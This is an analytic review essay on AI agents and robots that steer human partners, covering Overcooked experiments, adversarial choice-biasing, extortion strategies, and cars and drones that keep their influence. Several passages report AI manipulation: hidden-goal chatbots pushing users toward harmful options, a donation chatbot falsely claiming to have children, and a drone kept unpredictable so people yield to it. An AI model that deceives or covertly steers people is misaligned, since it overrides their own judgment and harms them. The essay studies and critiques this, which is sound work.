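For their first experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games between pairs of people under the standard rules. In five more games, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters. The other player didn't know about this reward, so she couldn't predict what her partner would do, which led to some bad play and made the recordings more varied. Each game lasted 1,200 timesteps, so the agent had 30,000 timesteps of play to learn from.

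The researchers then relabelled the recordings by recalculating the rewards under new rules. In Asymmetric Advantages, a soup earned double if the agent's human partner delivered it. In Forced Coordination, it earned double if it contained only tomatoes. The recorded players had pursued neither bonus, but their games could now be used as training data for both.

Three other methods served as comparisons for the agent. One imitated all the recorded play, and another imitated only the ten games with the highest reward. The third, Fictitious Co-Play, used no human data. It trains a population of artificial cooks by having each one play with copies of itself in a simulator, which gave it an advantage over the offline agent, which had no simulator to train in.

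Ten people tested the agents, and the researchers collected 30 games of 400 timesteps for each layout and method. Nobody told the testers about the bonuses. According to Science News, the offline agent and its partners averaged about 220 points with the delivery bonus, roughly 50% more than the best competitor. With the tomato bonus, they averaged about 165, roughly double the best competitor's score. The offline agent also did better than the others under the standard rules.

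Hong and colleagues explain that an agent trained by imitation can't play better than the people it copies, and those people divided the work badly even under the rules they knew. They think Fictitious Co-Play fails because it can't cope with a partner whose strategy is poor.

In one game with the delivery bonus, the agent put a plate on the counter near its partner and left to collect ingredients for the next soup. The partner, who was carrying an onion, dropped it, took the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked the recordings and found no case of a player placing a plate this way, although players had picked up plates by mistake and then left them on counters. This is fairly good evidence for stitching, because the agent had seen only the parts of this strategy, and the imitating agents, trained on the same games, scored much lower.

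It is harder to judge how much plate placement contributed to the score. If the Berkeley version kept the usual 20 points per soup, an average of 220 could mean eleven ordinary soups or five and a half delivered by the human at double points. The agent could also have raised the human's share of deliveries by never delivering soup itself. That would be a sensible division of labour, and arguably influence too, but it would not require the agent to pass plates.

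### Blocking the onions

The agent in the first experiment chose its actions from the current state alone, which shows where the partner is standing but not whether she is heading for the onions or the tomatoes. For the second experiment, Hong and colleagues gave the agent an estimate of the partner's latent strategy and used two layouts where cooks can block each other's way, Open Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit. In both layouts, tomato-only soups earned double.

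Hong and colleagues recorded 20 new games per layout, again of 1,200 timesteps. This time they told one player about the bonus and told the other only that she was missing some information, so that the informed player would try to influence her partner and the partner would respond. Because the recordings contained attempts at steering, the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can invent a manoeuvre, as the researchers acknowledge. They wanted to know whether an agent could influence a partner's strategy and adapt as that strategy changed.

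The method uses an encoder f and a decoder d, as LILI does, but the encoder updates its estimate z of the partner's strategy during the game, from the recent history h. Training maximises

average of log d(s′ | s, a, z) − average of D_KL( f(z | h) ‖ p₀(z) )

The first part rewards accurate predictions of the next state. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current estimate and p₀, the estimate from the previous timestep. Subtracting it discourages the encoder from changing its estimate abruptly without good reason.

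In practice, the researchers simplified the decoder. A partner's strategy mostly affects where she moves, so they had the decoder predict which of six actions she would take next, using z alone. Suppose she steps left. If z contains nothing useful and the decoder gave that step a probability of 0.3, the log-probability is −1.20. If z captures that she is heading for the onions on the left and the probability rises to 0.7, the log-probability rises to −0.36. Training favours an encoder that makes the second prediction possible.

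Conservative Q-learning then estimates Q(s, a, z), so the value of a move depends on what the partner seems to be doing. Blocking the partner takes time that the agent could spend cooking, so it is worthwhile only if she would otherwise fetch onions. In Hong and colleagues' example game, the agent blocked its partner's access to the onions until it inferred that she was no longer going for them, then returned to its own work. Science News reports that the agent blocked the onions repeatedly until people left them alone. Micah Carroll, the first author of the 2019 Overcooked study, told the magazine that one could see this as coercion.

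Hong and colleagues compared this agent with four others. An imitating agent and the plain offline agent from the first experiment both ignored the past. A "memory" agent received the same history as the new agent but had no separate training objective for predicting the partner. The fourth was an offline version of LILI, which inferred the partner's strategy and which the researchers adapted to update its estimate during the game. The memory agent and the new agent both scored far above the two that ignored the past. The new agent also beat the memory agent, which surprised the researchers because the two had the same information. They suspect that neural networks learn more easily when predicting the partner's behaviour and learning how to respond have separate objectives. The new agent also scored well above the offline LILI. Science News puts the gain from inferring the partner's strategy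 at roughly 50% on average.

Hong and colleagues call this "long-term influence", but a test game lasted only 400 timesteps. The encoder took only the last four states as input, which is enough to show which way a person is walking but probably not a settled plan. An agent could respond well to a partner's direction at every moment without ever changing the partner's habits. We have to judge whether people came to prefer tomatoes from what they did later in the game, when nobody was blocking them.

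### Did the partners change what they did?

An agent could score higher with human partners just because it is better at cooking. To rule this out, Hong and colleagues replaced the human in the second experiment with a scripted partner that always picks up onions, whatever the agent does. All five agents then scored about the same. So the new agent was not much better at the parts of the task it could do alone, and its advantage depended on having a partner who could respond.

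This is a useful control, but it doesn't separate influence from adaptation. A person may fetch an onion, then a tomato, then a plate, and an agent that reads these changes well can fit its own work around them. This skill gives little advantage with a partner that never varies, so an agent that only adapted could also lose its lead. A partner that keeps adding onions also makes the tomato bonus hard to earn, which may have brought all the scores closer together. The researchers ran this control only for the second experiment, so it doesn't apply to plate placement.

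Hong and colleagues' other check is to compare the beginning of a game with the end. In both experiments, pairs earned far more in the last 100 timesteps than in the first 100. They argue that the agent in the second experiment changes its behaviour only if its partner does, so the rise there must mean that the partner had moved towards better coordination.

Some rise is likely even if nobody learns anything, though, because a normal game starts with empty pots and the first soup takes time. Suppose two cooks deliver the first soup at timestep 70 and another every 40 timesteps after that. They deliver one soup in the first 100 timesteps and three in the last 100 (at 310, 350 and 390). That is a rise of 40 points under standard scoring, or 80 if every soup earns the bonus, even though they work at a constant pace. Hong and colleagues show the rise only for their own agents. If the imitating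 agents or the scripted partner produced a much smaller rise from the same empty pots, the argument would be considerably stronger.

Practice is another possible cause. The same ten people tested the agents in both experiments. Based on the numbers of layouts, methods and games, each person played an average of 24 games in the first experiment and 30 in the second, enough to become much better at the game. Practice would inflate the new agent's advantage if people tended to play with it late. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) guarded against this by giving its 40 participants the agents in random order, and participants in *CooT* (2025), another Overcooked study, played an unscored warm-up first. Hong and colleagues report neither an order of play nor a warm-up.

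*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) provides some evidence on the effects of practice. In its Cramped Room experiment, people played 20 games with the same partner, either another person or an agent trained by playing with itself. The 18 human pairs improved steadily. The 23 people paired with the agent did not improve significantly, perhaps because the agent could do most of the work alone. This is mildly reassuring for the Berkeley result, since it suggests that practice with an agent doesn't have to raise the score. But the people paired with the agent also made a growing share of the deliveries, although nobody had trained the agent to cause this. Under the Berkeley delivery bonus, the same drift would have earned extra points and looked like successful steering. The experiment was small, was run to demonstrate software, and used a different layout, so it shows only that such drift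 can happen.

Players might also have worked out the bonus themselves. If the running score was on the screen, as it was in *CooT*, an attentive player could have noticed that a tomato soup earned twice as much and switched to tomatoes without being blocked. An agent that produced more tomato soups would have given players more chances to notice.

Stefanos Nikolaidis, who directs a robotics lab at the University of Southern California and was not involved in the study, told Science News that the problem was important and the method had potential. But he wished the researchers had better documented the behaviour in the training recordings and how the agent raised the score by changing what people did. Simple counts would help, such as how often the agent left a plate near a partner and how often the partner took it, or how often people headed for the onions before and after the agent first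 blocked them. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* reports who delivered each dish, and a similar count in the Berkeley study would have shown whether its agent got people to deliver more. Hong and colleagues instead describe one game for each manoeuvre and report average scores with standard errors. They give no significance tests, whereas *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* reports them for its games with people, corrected for multiple comparisons.

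In the example games, the agent sometimes changed what a partner did, and the scripted partner makes it unlikely that the agent's advantage in the second experiment came from better solo play. It is unclear how often the steering worked and how much of the extra score came from it.

### From kitchens to conversations

Hong and colleagues proposed testing their findings in dialogue systems next, and Hong told Science News that he was working on chatbots. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier chatbot (2019) that was trained offline on recorded conversations to elicit positive responses from its users.

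In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to ask for donations to the charity Save the Children. They started from 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate up to $2. These contained too few good strategies for the agent to combine, so the researchers had a language model review each conversation with its outcome known, suggest better replies, and write how the conversation might have continued. The added dialogues made the dataset five times as large. Unlike the agent in the kitchen, this one learned from imagined human responses as well as real ones.

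Fifteen people talked to the agents and could keep whatever they didn't donate. The new agent's average reward, based on the size of the donation, was 0.57. An agent trained on entirely invented dialogues got 0.52, and the best agent that used only prompting got 0.51. The standard deviation for the new agent was 0.75, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The gap was much wider with simulated users (0.85 against 0.64 for the runner-up). A language model played these users, and the researchers had prompted half of them to be unfriendly or skeptical. The abstract's claim that the agent "greatly outperforms" others in a study with real humans is too strong, at least for donations. In one printed conversation, a user said she had her own children to worry about, and the agent falsely claimed to have children too.

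*Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) takes another approach, which leaves the language model unchanged. A small separate network learns from past dialogues to predict how likely various outcomes are if the model pursues a certain strategy. In the paper's example, appealing to a charity's credibility has a 40% chance of reassuring the user and a 30% chance of making her distrustful because the appeal is vague. The language model uses these forecasts to revise its plan before it replies. The estimates come from offline reinforcement learning, as in the kitchen, but the training dialogues came from a language-model agent rather than pairs of people.

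As of February 2026, Hong's publication list included several more papers on language models but no further study of influence in Overcooked. Nobody else seems to have published a replication by October 2026. Recent Overcooked research is mostly about predicting partners and adapting to them. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), for instance, tests how well its agent predicts a partner's next move. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, an agent that expects its partner to deliver a finished soup gets onions ready for the next pot. Sheng and Paleja's steering agent is closer in aim to the Berkeley work, but it trained with artificial teammates in a simulator.

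## How strongly can people be steered, and does it last?

The Berkeley study did not establish how often its agent changed what people did. Simpler tasks make this easier to measure. If two buttons give rewards equally often, people have no reason to favour either, so how strongly they prefer one shows how well somebody has steered them.

### Two squares that pay equally often

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a steering agent, which they call an adversary, for a task in which a person repeatedly chooses between a left and a right square. The person sees a smiling face, worth one cent, if the chosen square pays and a sad face if it doesn't. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square will pay. The adversary is rewarded when the person chooses one particular square, the target, but over the whole task it must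 set each square to pay exactly 25 times.

First, a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, learned from recordings of 484 people doing the task without an adversary to predict people's choices. The adversary was then trained on this network by trial and error. During the experiment, the network updated its summary after each choice a person made, and the adversary used that summary to decide where to place the next rewards.

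The 157 people who faced the adversary chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest (p < 0.001). Steering worked somewhat less well on real people than on the network, which had chosen the target 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the recordings may have differed from those in the test. They add that an adversary can push people into situations the recordings don't cover, a known problem in offline reinforcement learning.

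The adversary works mainly by timing. It puts rewards on the target when the person is likely to choose it and uses up the other square's rewards when she is unlikely to choose that square. Suppose she chooses the target 70 times in 100, and the adversary places all its rewards at moments when she is 90% likely to do so. On average, she collects 22.5 of the target's 25 rewards and 2.5 of the other square's. She is therefore rewarded about one time in three when she chooses the target and one time in twelve when she chooses the other square. Her preference for the target is reasonable, given what she has seen. The adversary can produce this preference only because she never learns what the square she didn't choose would have given her. An agent in Overcooked lacks this advantage because both players see the whole kitchen.

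Steering also depended on having a good model of the learner. The adversary trained on human choices got a standard learning algorithm to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for an adversary trained on that algorithm. The adversary trained on the algorithm got the network that imitated people to choose the target 58.1% of the time.

In another task, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which made up 10% of the 350 trials. Here the adversary could choose only when the rare shapes appeared, and it didn't see how the person was responding. It put more of them towards the end, when people make more mistakes. The 139 people who got this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random, a small but reliable difference (p < 0.001).

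### A competition to bias choices

The task with the two squares came from Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They launched an academic competition to test whether "choice engineering", which uses quantitative models of choice to influence people, is more effective than the qualitative psychological principles that salesmen, educators and policymakers commonly use.

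The organisers recruited 3,521 people and paired each with one competing algorithm for 100 choices, again with 25 rewards on each side. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes one of these algorithms. If a person chose the favoured side, it gave rewards in a regular pattern, with the gap between them growing from one choice to four. If the person chose the other side, they at first got nothing, and the pattern on the favoured side also stopped.

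Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) reported in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful method in the competition, a result they describe as a proof of concept. This fits the earlier finding that an adversary does best against the learner it has modelled. But the competition's task had small stakes, and people had no prior preference between the options and couldn't do anything to the algorithm in return.

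### Partners who can retaliate

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested their method in a game where both sides depend on each other and people can respond to bad treatment by cooperating less. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units and could send some of them to the adversary, which played the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to return.

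The researchers trained two versions on the same model of human investors. One earned reward for its own earnings, while the other lost reward according to the gap between the two players' total earnings, so it did best when they ended with equal totals. For example, if the investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning 10 leaves each player with 20.

The selfish version began with generous repayments, which encouraged people to invest, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Playing with 209 people, it earned significantly more than either the fair version or a trustee that repaid at random. The fair version, tested with 155 people, also repaid generously early on to encourage small investors, but it left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two. The same method and model of human investors could therefore exploit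 people or treat them fairly, depending on the reward.

Ten rounds may be too few for people to respond effectively to a partner who turns selfish. A longer test used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each player might get 30 cents if both cooperate and 10 cents if both defect, but if only one defects, that player gets 50 cents and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but players who meet repeatedly can do better by cooperating.

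The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can exploit this repetition with an extortionate strategy. It looks only at the previous round and sometimes answers cooperation with defection, at rates chosen so that, over many rounds,

partner's payoff − P = s × (extortioner's payoff − P)

where P is the payoff when both defect and s lies between 0 and 1. If s is one third, the extortioner gains three cents above P for every cent the partner gains. She can improve her own payoff only by improving the extortioner's even more.

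Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a program, without telling them what kind of opponent they had. Thirty faced an extortionate program, and the other thirty faced a generous one, which ties the two payoffs together in a similar way but never scores higher than the student.

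Against a person who always cooperates, the stronger of the two extortionate programs cooperates in about 64% of rounds. With the payoffs above, the person would average 19 cents a round and the program 37. If she always defected, both would end up with 10. She therefore does best by cooperating, but refusing to cooperate would cost her only 9 cents a round and the program 27, and many of the students did refuse.

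| | Extortionate programs | Generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| People's cooperation, all rounds | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| First ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| People who refused to cooperate in the last ten rounds | a third | 1 in 30 |

The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, as the theory predicts. But they averaged 19.2 and 20.8 cents a round, while the generous programs averaged 23.5 and 23.7. Hilbe and colleagues interpret people's refusals to cooperate as costly punishment. When people cooperated 10% less with the stronger extortionate program, they lost about 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9.

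Some people may not have meant to punish the program, though. Across the experiment, people cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. Somebody who followed those two percentages would cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 63% with the generous ones, which is most of the observed gap. The extortionate programs also opened with a defection and never cooperated after a round in which the person had defected, so the person always had to cooperate first to restore cooperation. Still, more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions, which supports the punishment explanation for at least some of them. In either case, people cooperated less than the extortionate strategy required.

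Retaliation doesn't always stop extortion. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some human players could win a €10 bonus for outcompeting their partners. They kept extorting even as their partners withheld cooperation, and only the bonus made this profitable. A machine that earned extra reward for outperforming its partner would have a similar reason to persist.

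How strongly people can be steered also depends on power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, extortionate players in the stronger position averaged 27.1 cents, while others in that position averaged 22.1. The extortionate players' partners got 16.1 cents instead of 22.1, but they didn't cooperate significantly less. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that extortion succeeded only in games where it can form part of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down. A partner who has little power to refuse is therefore easier to exploit than the students in Hilbe's experiment were.

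### Hidden goals in conversation

An agent that talks can steer people without controlling any payoffs. Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral chatbot or to one of two chatbots with hidden goals. In financial decisions, about 60% of people with a hidden-goal chatbot shifted towards harmful options, compared with 36% of those with the neutral one. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were about 42% and 13%. Google DeepMind's 2026 study of harmful manipulation, with 10,101 participants, also found that a language model could change people's beliefs and behaviour when instructed to manipulate them, though the results varied by topic. Unlike agents that learn in a shared game, these chatbots were given their goals in instructions and did not discover by trial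 and error that steering people is rewarded. The participants were also making their own decisions, so they had no joint task in which to retaliate. And they had little chance to learn how the chatbot behaves in a short conversation, whereas a player in a long game can see the same tactic many times.

### Drivers who stopped yielding

Repeated exposure can weaken influence considerably. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a simulated car that used the leader-follower planning of Sadigh and colleagues to slow people down. Each participant encountered the car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

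Forty-five online participants watched the start of each encounter and then chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Between their first and last encounters, they became significantly more likely to pass overall, on the highway, and at the intersection (p < 0.001 for each). The change at the roundabout was not significant (p = 0.248). There was little influence to lose there, since people had rarely yielded even at first, perhaps because they thought they had right of way.

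Another ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. In all three settings, including the roundabout, they made significantly more progress in their last encounter than in their first. The lack of change among online participants at the roundabout is therefore not good evidence that influence lasts there.

Sagheb and colleagues knew that people might simply become better drivers, so they had the ten drivers practise without any autonomous cars until they reached expert-level scores. This rules out better control of the car as an explanation. But the drivers couldn't learn how to get past another car on an empty road, and the study had no comparison car that wasn't trying to slow people down, so some of the change may reflect a general skill at dealing with traffic. However, the online participants also learned to pass, even though they had no driving to practise.

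These drivers had good reason to escape the influence, because yielding lowered their score. The students who played the prisoner's dilemma against generous programs gained by cooperating, and they cooperated more as the game went on. Repetition seems to weaken influence that harms people and can strengthen influence that benefits them, though the two experiments differ in so many ways that this comparison is only suggestive. It's hard to say which case applies to a partner in a kitchen who doesn't know about a bonus.

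People don't always escape being steered, even when they have a clear reason to. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul had adults play 300 rounds against one of eight programs that exploited patterns in their moves. To avoid losing, the players needed to recognise how they were predictable, but they failed to outwit the programs. The car, by contrast, planned every encounter using the same assumptions about the driver, however often she had already driven round it.

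### When the driver's way of reacting changes

Sagheb and colleagues blame the car's model of the driver, which predicts on the twelfth encounter, just as on the first, that she will slow down if the car merges in front of her. In LILI, her strategy can change between interactions, but always by the same rule.

In their 2025 paper, Sagheb and colleagues let the rule change too. Their model of the person has three parts:

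a_H = π(s, z)

next z = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

next φ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

Here, s is the state of the road, and a_R and a_H are the robot's and the human's actions. The latent strategy z describes how she is currently driving, for example defensively or aggressively. The new element, φ, describes how she reacts to the robot. At first, she might react to the car merging by driving defensively. After several merges, φ may have changed so that she reacts to the same manoeuvre by accelerating and passing.

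Older methods are special cases of this model. If φ never changes, the model reduces to the kind used in LILI. The leader-follower planner leaves out φ and sets z to the robot's own plan, which assumes the driver already knows that plan.

The robot can see the road but not z or φ, so it keeps a probability for each possible value and updates these as it watches her drive. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward over the whole series of encounters. A merge now counts for its immediate benefit and for what it may teach her. The problem quickly becomes too large to solve exactly, so the researchers used approximations.

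In one of their simulations, the driver became more assertive if the car had merged in front of her in more than three of the last six encounters. A car that merged every time would trigger this change after its fourth merge, while one that merged every other time would never trigger it. Over 100 encounters, the new planner slowed simulated drivers more than the leader-follower planner did and had fewer collisions. In three further simulations (a chase, a driving task and a robot arm reaching for objects), it also influenced its partners more often than a method based on latent strategies. These partners were programs whose reactions changed in just the way the new model allows for, which gave it an obvious advantage.

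The researchers then tested the new planner with 20 people on the highway and at the intersection. Each person met three cars 60 times each: one with the leader-follower planner, one with the same planner plus random variation in its steering and speed, and one with the new planner. All three cars could influence people at the start. By the end, people had learned to avoid the influence of the first two, but the third still slowed them on the highway and crossed ahead of them at the intersection. In both settings, people made significantly less progress with the third car than with either of the others (p < 0.001).

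The tests behind these figures treat each of hundreds of encounters as a separate data point, although only 20 people took part, so the p-values probably overstate how well the result would carry over to other drivers. The direction of the result is more convincing than its precision, because each driver met every car, in a balanced order, which makes it unlikely that one car happened to get more cautious people.

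### Influence through unpredictability

In their first paper, Sagheb and colleagues had tried a different way of keeping influence, which was to make the robot harder to anticipate. They proposed three changes to the leader-follower planner. The simplest adds random noise to the robot's actions, within limits meant to prevent crashes. Another pays the robot for taking paths unlike its earlier ones. The last pays it for keeping the person unsure of what it is trying to do:

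robot's reward = task reward + λ × H(b)

where b is the person's belief about the robot's goals after the encounter, H is entropy and λ sets the weight. Suppose she is wondering whether the robot cares about avoiding collisions. If she is 90% sure that it does, H is 0.33. If she thinks it equally likely either way, H rises to 0.69, so the robot earns more by leaving her in doubt.

This last method reduced simulated drivers' progress more than the ordinary planner or random noise did. The researchers then used a drone to test it on 11 people. Participants walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower, and the drone repeatedly crossed their path. An ordinary drone always gave way when a person came within a fixed distance. The unpredictable one switched at random between giving way early and holding its course until the person was very close. Each participant met each drone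 25 times.

The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing up (p < 0.001), which the researchers took to mean that people yielded to it more. But a drone that waits until someone is very close before giving way may back up less even if that person walks exactly as they otherwise would. The study also gives only weak evidence that influence fades, since the ordinary drone backed up more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09). The 2025 paper reports on the same 11 people, as a test of a simplified version of the new framework, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier results.

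In the later driving study, adding random noise to the same plan made a car's steering erratic but didn't preserve its influence on people. Participants rated the new planner's car as the least predictable of the three, although it had the same reward as the others, with no bonus for unpredictability. Its unpredictability came from planning around how people would adapt. It may have kept its influence because people couldn't anticipate it or because it chose better moments to merge, and the study can't separate these explanations.

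The car's success came with drawbacks for the human drivers. They made less progress, and they reported having to change their driving more than with either of the other cars. Any reduction in collisions benefited them, but it appeared only at the intersection. On the highway, the new planner's car had about as many collisions as the noisy one.

Another drawback of the drone's method is that it hides the drone's intentions. Sagheb and colleagues note that designers usually try to make a robot's intentions clear, and they openly propose the opposite, a robot that may "mislead" people to keep its influence. The drone left people unsure whether it would avoid hitting them. Someone who can't tell whether a drone will stop has to wait even when it would have let her pass, while she could walk on safely if she had learned that it always stops.

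## When does steering help the partner, and when does it harm?

The car and the drone that Sagheb and colleagues tested achieved their goals but left people worse off. Hong and colleagues wanted to use influence more helpfully. In their opening example, a person and a robot are cooking together, and the person starts chopping tomatoes for a salad because the tomatoes are close by. The robot is bad at plating, so dinner would be ready sooner if it made the salad and she plated the main course. The robot might get her to switch by putting a plate beside her.

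Steering of this kind is likely to help the partner if:

- the agent's reward matches what the partner wants,
- the agent knows something that the partner doesn't,
- the agent's picture of the world is right, and
- telling the partner wouldn't work as well.

In the salad example, both cooks want dinner, and the robot judges its own plating correctly. But if the robot can talk, it could ask its human partner to do the plating instead of steering her into it.

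### The hidden bonus

In the Berkeley game, the agent had more information than its partners only because nobody had told them about the bonus for certain soups. That information was correct, since the researchers wrote the scoring rule. It is less clear whether the agent's reward matched the partners' aims. The steering helped partners who wanted the highest possible total, including the bonus, but those trying to deliver as many soups as possible, the aim under the standard rules, lost time whenever the agent blocked them.

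The agent had no way to tell its partners that soups counted double if the partners delivered them. The researchers could have told them in one sentence, just as they told some of the recorded players about the tomato bonus. They didn't test the agents with partners who knew the rule, so we don't know how much steering would have added. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such tactics would be unnecessary with fully rational people who understood exactly what to do.

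Real people coordinate badly even under rules they know, so an informed partner might still benefit from help. For example, she could be holding an onion on the far side of the kitchen when the soup is ready, and an agent that put a plate within her reach would save her a trip. Blocking onions is harder to defend, because a partner who knows that only tomato soups earn the bonus has little reason to fetch onions. Blocking them wastes the agent's time and perhaps hers.

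### When the agent is wrong

Hong and colleagues write that an agent can act as a kind of coach when it knows more than people do. But if it lacks knowledge, especially about what people value, it may steer them towards the wrong objective, or towards one that suits a situation they aren't in. Their example is recommender systems, which they blame for wasted time on social media and for polarization. They consider making agents properly uncertain about people's values and situations a crucial next step.

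In the earlier plate example, uncertainty about the bonus would change when the agent steers its partner. A soup scored 40 if the partner delivered it and 20 if the agent did. Placing the plate took a detour that lowered the score by 5 points but raised her chance of delivering from 0.2 to 0.7. On average, the detour gains 5 points if the bonus for her delivery applies and loses 5 if the bonus has lapsed. An agent certain of the bonus will place the plate every time. An agent that thinks the bonus applies with probability q expects to gain 10q − 5, so it places the plate only if q is above one half.

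This protects the partner against mistakes about the score. It doesn't protect her if the score itself leaves out something she cares about.

### A cost that the score omits

Suppose each delivery harms the partner outside the game, for example by hurting her wrist, and we count that harm as a loss of 12 points for her. Placing the plate still raises the team's expected score by 5, from 24 to 29. It also raises her expected number of deliveries by 0.5, which gives her an expected loss of 0.5 × 12 = 6 points. Even if she values every team point as much as the agent does, the plate leaves her 1 point worse off. With these numbers, the steering leaves her worse off whenever the loss per delivery is more than 10 points.

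None of this shows in the score, so the agent keeps placing the plate.

Telling her about the bonus would work better, because she knows about her wrist. The table shows the team's expected score minus her private cost. It assumes that telling her takes no time and that she then chooses the action that maximizes this value.

| What the agent does | If a delivery costs her 12 | If a delivery costs her 25 |
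|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 21.6 | 19 |
| Places the plate | 20.6 | 11.5 |
| Tells her about the bonus | 28 | 20 |

If the pain of a delivery is as bad for her as losing 12 points, the extra 20 points are worth it, and she delivers every soup. If it is as bad as losing 25, she leaves every soup to the agent. The plate pushes her towards delivering in both cases. If the agent instead tells her what it knows, she can weigh that against the pain, which only she can judge.

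### Coaching a drone pilot

Some knowledge is hard to pass on in words. A beginner who has heard how to fly a drone through a gate will probably still crash it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a coach that teaches drone racing in a simulator by sharing the controls. A separate expert policy works out what a skilled pilot would do, and the drone carries out a blend:

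executed command = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command

The coach sets λ for each control. At 1, the expert flies the drone, and at 0, the learner is on her own.

An assistant that earned reward for fast laps would have a reason never to let go of the controls. Wang and colleagues wanted to reward the coach for how well the learner would fly if all help stopped. Because this is expensive to calculate, they trained the coach on simulated learners and rewarded it whenever a learner's skill rose. In the model, a learner can improve after a success or after a failure:

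chance of improving = P(success) × α_S + P(failure) × α_F

Here α_S and α_F are the chances that a pilot improves after a success and after a failure. The researchers assumed that α_S is highest for beginners and that α_F grows with skill. For a beginner with α_S = 0.10 and α_F = 0.02, help that raises her chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9 also raises her chance of improving from 0.052 to 0.092. For a better pilot with α_S = 0.04 and α_F = 0.08 (these numbers are invented), the same help lowers the chance of improving from 0.064 to 0.044. The coach therefore has a reason to help beginners and to let better pilots make mistakes. In the researchers' examples, the coach gave the beginner more help and varied it sharply around the gates.

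Thirty-three people, mostly beginners, each trained with one of three coaches for 15 laps, or about 40 minutes. They controlled only the steering. One comparison coach reduced its help on a fixed schedule. The other, a copilot, corrected the learner only as much as needed to keep the drone safe and on course. Everybody flew two laps without help before training and two after.

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
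|---|---|---|
| Trained to build skill | 27.9% (p = 0.005) | 3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Fixed schedule | 11.3% (p = 0.21) | 2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Copilot | 6.2% (p = 0.62) | 1.11 (p = 0.38) |

The study doesn't establish the significant gains over the other coaches claimed in its abstract. Direct comparisons between the coaches gave p-values between 0.09 and 0.16. The new coach did better by a fair margin in all four comparisons, so a study with more than 11 people per group might well confirm its advantage. No group practised without a coach, so some of the improvement could come from practice alone. All three coaches also gave the same spoken hints and on-screen cues, and no group received only those, so the study can't show whether sharing the controls works better than telling people what to do.

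Even so, this is one of the clearer examples of influence that serves the person. The coach's reward depended on the learner's own ability, and she could check the result by flying alone. But Wang and colleagues model the learner as wanting good laps now, with as much help as she can get, while the coach works to improve her later laps, so it may let her crash when she would rather have help. Learners didn't seem to resent this, since they were less likely than those with the other two coaches to say that their coach intervened too much.

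### Robots that find out what people want

A partner often knows something that the agent needs to know, such as which dish she is making. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) designed robots that steer people into revealing their goals (*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*).

The method looks for "critical decision points", which are states where people with different goals would do different things next. Suppose the ingredients for both a salad and a stew are on the counter. If the person puts the kale in a bowl, she is making the salad, and if she puts it in a pan, she is making the stew. For each state s, the robot calculates

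M(s) = the sum over pairs of goals g and g′ of D( next action under g, next action under g′ )

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If salad makers use the bowl nine times out of ten and stew makers one time in ten, D is 0.8 on a common measure. If both would fetch an onion next, D is 0. The robot looks a few moves ahead and chooses actions that get on with the task and lead towards states where M is high. In the kitchen, it tends to do jobs that many recipes share, such as fetching water, which leaves the revealing steps to the person.

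In simulation, the 30 recipes took an average of 18.7 steps if nobody wasted a move. Pairs needed 0.7 extra steps with this robot, 7 with a robot that always sought the most information, and 11 with one that updated its beliefs from what it saw but didn't try to get the person to reveal more. The person benefits because the robot stops fetching things she doesn't need. But the simulated people never made mistakes or changed their minds, and in the two demonstrations with a real robot, one of the researchers played the human. No one has yet tested whether other people would find the robot helpful.

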